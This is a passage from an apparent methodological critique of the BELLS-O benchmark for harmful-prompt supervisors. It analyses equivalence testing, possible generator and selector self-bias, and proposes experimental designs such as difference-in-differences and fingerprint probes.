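The argument assumes that the other supervisors' scores did not change. Finding no statistically significant change doesn't establish this, because a test can easily miss a small change. The November version makes the same point about comparisons between systems, and its results include an example. Of the 91 harmful input prompts on which ministral-3b-2512 and PolyGuard-Qwen disagreed, ministral-3b-2512 detected 46 and PolyGuard-Qwen detected 45. The p-value is 1.0, so there is no evidence of a difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.6 to +1.8 points, so either system could still be better by more than a point.

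An equivalence test checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and conclude that two results are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the usual 5% level, one for each end of the margin. For the two supervisors above, the interval runs from about −1.3 to +1.5 points, so they can be considered equivalent with a margin of two points but not with a margin of one.

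The same test works for one supervisor before and after paraphrasing. Let *b* be the number of prompts that it detects only in the old wording and *c* the number that it detects only in the new wording. With 1,100 harmful prompts, the change in its detection rate is

(*c* − *b*) / 1,100,

and when the change is small, its standard error is about √(*b* + *c*) / 1,100.

Suppose a supervisor loses 20 detections and gains 16. Its score falls by 0.4 points, which is not significant on an ordinary significance test (p is about 0.6). The 90% interval runs from −1.3 to +0.5 points, so the supervisor fails an equivalence test with a margin of one point but passes one with a margin of 1.5.

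Publishing *b* and *c* would also reveal changes that cancel out. A supervisor that loses 40 detections and gains 40 others keeps the same score, but the wording clearly affects its verdicts. It also does not pass this test for staying within one point, because its interval extends about 1.3 points either side of zero.

The margin should depend on what people use the benchmark for. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B leads the input set and is two points ahead of ministral-3b-2512, so a one-point bias would be half of that gap. One point seems a reasonable margin for comparing the top systems, while a buyer who only wants to rule out poor supervisors could accept three. Researchers need to choose the margin before they see the results, or they can always find one that the data will pass.

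### Comparing prompts by origin

In the November version, Waibl and colleagues added a check that doesn't use the first run. They compared each supervisor's detection rate on the 380 reworded synthetic prompts with its rate on the 720 other prompts. If the Mistral generator's fingerprint still made its prompts easier for supervisors from the same family, the gap between the two rates should be larger for those supervisors than for the rest. Detection rates were higher on the synthetic prompts for 20 of the 24 supervisors, with a median gap of 2.8 points. The table gives the percentages for the Mistral family.

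| Supervisor | Hand-written | Existing datasets | Synthetic | Gap between synthetic and all others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ministral-3b-2512 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 | +4.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.1 | 91.3 | 93.5 | +4.8 |
| WildGuard | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.9 | +2.1 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 84.7 | 97.1 | 93.2 | +1.2 |

Among the 24 supervisors, ordered by the size of the gap, these four rank 7th, 8th, 16th and 18th. Their average rank is 12.25, and four supervisors chosen at random would be expected to average 12.5. The authors conclude that there is no sign of a family advantage at the precision of the check. This ranking is better evidence than the score shift because it uses the same setup for every prompt and supervisor.

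However, each gap has a margin of error of about three to six points. For ministral-3b-2512 the margin is just under three, so its true gap could be as large as 7.7 points, or 4.9 more than the median. An advantage of that size on the synthetic prompts would add 1.7 points to its overall score. The check therefore makes a large remaining advantage unlikely but can't rule out one big enough to affect the top of the ranking. Without the synthetic prompts, ministral-3b-2512 would drop from fourth place to ninth, though only 1.6 points separate third place from ninth.

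A gap in percentage points can also understate a supervisor's advantage when its score is already close to 100%. For example, Xu and colleagues studied translation in languages with less training data, partly because all their models scored almost perfectly on the common ones, which made self-bias hard to measure.

Comparing misses accounts for this better. ministral-3b-2512 misses 8.8% of the other prompts but only 3.9% of the synthetic ones. This 56% reduction is the largest among the 24 supervisors, whose median is 24%. Mistral Large 3 misses 42% fewer, also well above the median. WildGuard and PolyGuard-Ministral, which other organisations built on Mistral models, are close to the median or below it. So Mistral's own two models might still have a small advantage, but the evidence is weak, since the reduction for ministral-3b-2512 could be from about 20% to 75%.

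The result also depends on the baseline prompts. The median supervisor does 8.7 points better on synthetic prompts than on hand-written ones, and the four Mistral-family supervisors do 6.4 to 8.9 points better, so they don't stand out. But the median supervisor does about two points worse on synthetic prompts than on prompts from existing datasets, while ministral-3b-2512 does 3.8 points better and Mistral Large 3 does 2.2 better.

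The hand-written prompts are probably the fairer baseline. The existing datasets are public, so developers of specialised guardrails may have trained on them. That would raise the guardrails' scores on the existing prompts and make Mistral's general-purpose models look relatively good on everything else. It might also explain why the first score of ministral-3b-2512 looked suspicious next to its results on other benchmarks. In November the model had the second-highest detection rate of all 24 supervisors on hand-written prompts, which carry no generator's fingerprint, but only the twelfth-highest on prompts from existing datasets. The model may be better at this task than older benchmarks suggest.

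This check can't be run on the fully synthetic output set, and Waibl and colleagues assume that paraphrasing worked equally well there. The assumption matters more for this set than for the input set because ministral-3b-2512 ranks first on it.

### The selector's own advantage

Two Claude models have the largest gaps in the comparison by origin. Claude Haiku 4.5 detects 77.4% of the synthetic prompts and 57.8% of the others, a gap of 19.6 points. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 12.2 points. Haiku was also the selector, and the authors acknowledge that its instructions to reject vague or trivial prompts may have favoured requests that Claude models find easy.

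Selection could explain the whole gap only if Haiku strongly favored prompts it would detect. If it would detect 58% of the 60 candidates in a category, or about 35, then reaching 77% on the 40 it kept would require keeping about 31 of those 35 and only 9 of the other 25. That is possible but seems unlikely, because Haiku was also selecting on other criteria. This calculation leaves out the later selection by people and the rewording, which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

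Some of the gap comes from the uneven mix of categories in the synthetic group, which contains 70 prompts about harm to minors, 40 about academic and professional dishonesty, and 30 from each of the other nine categories. Haiku detects 95% of all prompts about harm to minors, far more than in any other category. If its detection rate depended only on the category, the uneven mix would still produce a gap of about four points. For ministral-3b-2512, whose detection rate varies less across categories, it would produce a gap of only 0.2 points.

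Haiku's results also vary widely between prompts it did not help choose. It detects 41.9% of the hand-written prompts and 69.2% of those from existing datasets, a difference of 27 points, so a 20-point gap is not unusual for this model. OpenAI's omni-moderation, which did not help select the prompts, has a gap of 9.9 points. Haiku probably does much better when the harm is explicit, and the synthetic prompts may be more explicit than the hand-written ones regardless of who selected them. It is still reasonable to suspect a selector effect, particularly because the other Claude model has the second-largest gap, but the size of the effect is unknown.

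The bias has little effect on the ranking because Haiku scores so low. It is 21st of the 24 supervisors with the synthetic prompts and 22nd without them. If one of the leading supervisors had been the selector, the same bias could have determined which supervisor ranked first.

### A design that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would paraphrase both model-written prompts and human-written ones, which can't contain a generator fingerprint. Models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families could each write a set of harmful prompts to the same specification, and people could write a fourth. One paraphraser, unrelated to any of the supervisors, would then reword all four sets. Every supervisor would judge the original and reworded prompts in the same week with the same settings, so that the effect of a software update wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of paraphrasing.

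Paraphrasing the human-written prompts serves as a placebo test, because they have no generator fingerprint to remove. Any change in their scores must come from the new wording. The table shows invented detection rates, in percent, for a Mistral supervisor and the average for several unrelated supervisors.

| Prompts | Mistral supervisor | Unrelated supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-written, original | 97 | 92 |
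| Mistral-written, reworded | 89 | 90 |
| Human-written, original | 90 | 90 |
| Human-written, reworded | 87 | 89 |

On the Mistral-written prompts, paraphrasing lowers the Mistral supervisor's score by eight points and the others' scores by two, a difference of six points. On the human-written prompts, the Mistral supervisor's score falls by two points more than the others'. The Mistral supervisor is apparently more sensitive to the paraphraser's wording, and this accounts for two of the six points. The difference-in-differences method subtracts those two points, leaving four as the best estimate of the advantage that paraphrasing removed. Under the BELLS-O argument, all six would be due to the fingerprint.

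The same numbers also give an estimate of what is left. The Mistral supervisor's advantage is its lead on Mistral-written prompts minus its lead on human-written ones:

- Before paraphrasing: (97 − 92) − (90 − 90) = 5 points
- After paraphrasing: (89 − 90) − (87 − 89) = 1 point

In this example, paraphrasing weakened the advantage but didn't remove all of it. The score shift alone would never reveal the last point.

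The method assumes that, without a fingerprint, rewording would affect the two kinds of prompts in the same way. This may be wrong, especially for the BELLS-O paraphraser, which learned to make machine text more like human text and may change text that is already human quite differently. Prompts from the other generators can help identify the cause of the shift. If the Mistral supervisor's score also falls two points more than the others' on Qwen-written and Llama-written prompts, its extra sensitivity is probably general. If its score falls six points more on all machine-written prompts, it is reacting to machine style and not to a Mistral fingerprint.

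Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse by adding a fingerprint to prompts that don't have one, as Yuan and colleagues did in their test of language style. The Mistral generator and an unrelated model could each reword BELLS-O's 300 hand-written harmful prompts. If the Mistral supervisor's score rises only on the generator's version, wording alone can produce an advantage. This would take little work, because the prompts and the software already exist.

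The researchers could measure the selector effect in the same experiment by picking half of the synthetic prompts at random from those that people judged valid and letting Haiku choose the other half. If Haiku's selection favours Claude, the Claude supervisors' scores will rise more from the random half to Haiku's half than the other supervisors' scores will.

The main drawback is the number of prompts needed. In BELLS-O, ministral-3b-2512 and PolyGuard-Qwen gave different verdicts on about 8% of the harmful prompts. At that rate, 400 prompts in each set would measure the remaining advantage over one comparison supervisor to within about four percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to distinguish a small remaining advantage from none.

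Each set would need at least 530 prompts to exclude a remaining advantage of 2.9 points on the synthetic prompts, which equals one point on the full input set. Even if no advantage remained, each set would need about 1,700 prompts for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. Generating that many is easy, but writing them by hand is a lot of work. Averaging several comparison supervisors would somewhat reduce the number of prompts needed.

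Using several generators could also make the benchmark fairer. Yuan and colleagues combined benchmarks generated by seven models and had the models reword one another's questions at random. They also corrected the answer labels and gave more weight to the benchmarks that agreed best with the combined result. The average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Because the steps were combined, this doesn't show how much the rewording contributed. But comparing results with an independent benchmark is a more convincing check than a fall in one model's score.

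### Testing the text directly

Detection rates can show whether a supervisor still has an advantage, but not whether the generator can still be identified from the text. Testing that requires a fingerprint probe, such as a classifier that predicts which generator produced each prompt. The researchers would run the probe on both the original and the reworded prompts.

The classifier needs retraining on reworded text before the second test. If it is trained only on original prompts, it may fail on the reworded ones because they differ from its training data, even though they still contain traces it could learn to detect. The training and test prompts should also cover different topics, or the classifier may identify a generator by its most frequent subjects instead of its wording.

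A generator probe has to compare texts by different models. The story experiment in BELLS-O doesn't do this, because one model wrote both stories in each pair. A probe of that form on the paraphrased data therefore wouldn't supply the missing evidence, although the June version suggests it would.

Like a non-significant test, a failed probe doesn't show that the fingerprint is gone. If a classifier choosing between two generators is right on half of 380 prompts, its true accuracy could still be as high as about 55%, which is enough to identify the generator from the whole set. The researchers would need to state in advance what accuracy they consider negligible.

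The probe and the difference-in-differences estimate can disagree, and each combination has a different meaning.

| Can the probe still name the generator? | Does the related supervisor still have an advantage? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Paraphrasing didn't remove enough of the fingerprint |
| Yes | No | Traces remain, but they don't affect this supervisor's score |
| No | Yes | The advantage comes from something else, such as topics or labels, or the probe is too weak |
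| No | No | Any remaining fingerprint is too small for either test to detect |

The second result is as good as the fourth for someone who only wants a fair ranking. But a later supervisor might still respond to traces that don't affect today's supervisors, so the benchmark's makers would need to repeat the comparison whenever they add a new model from the generator's family.
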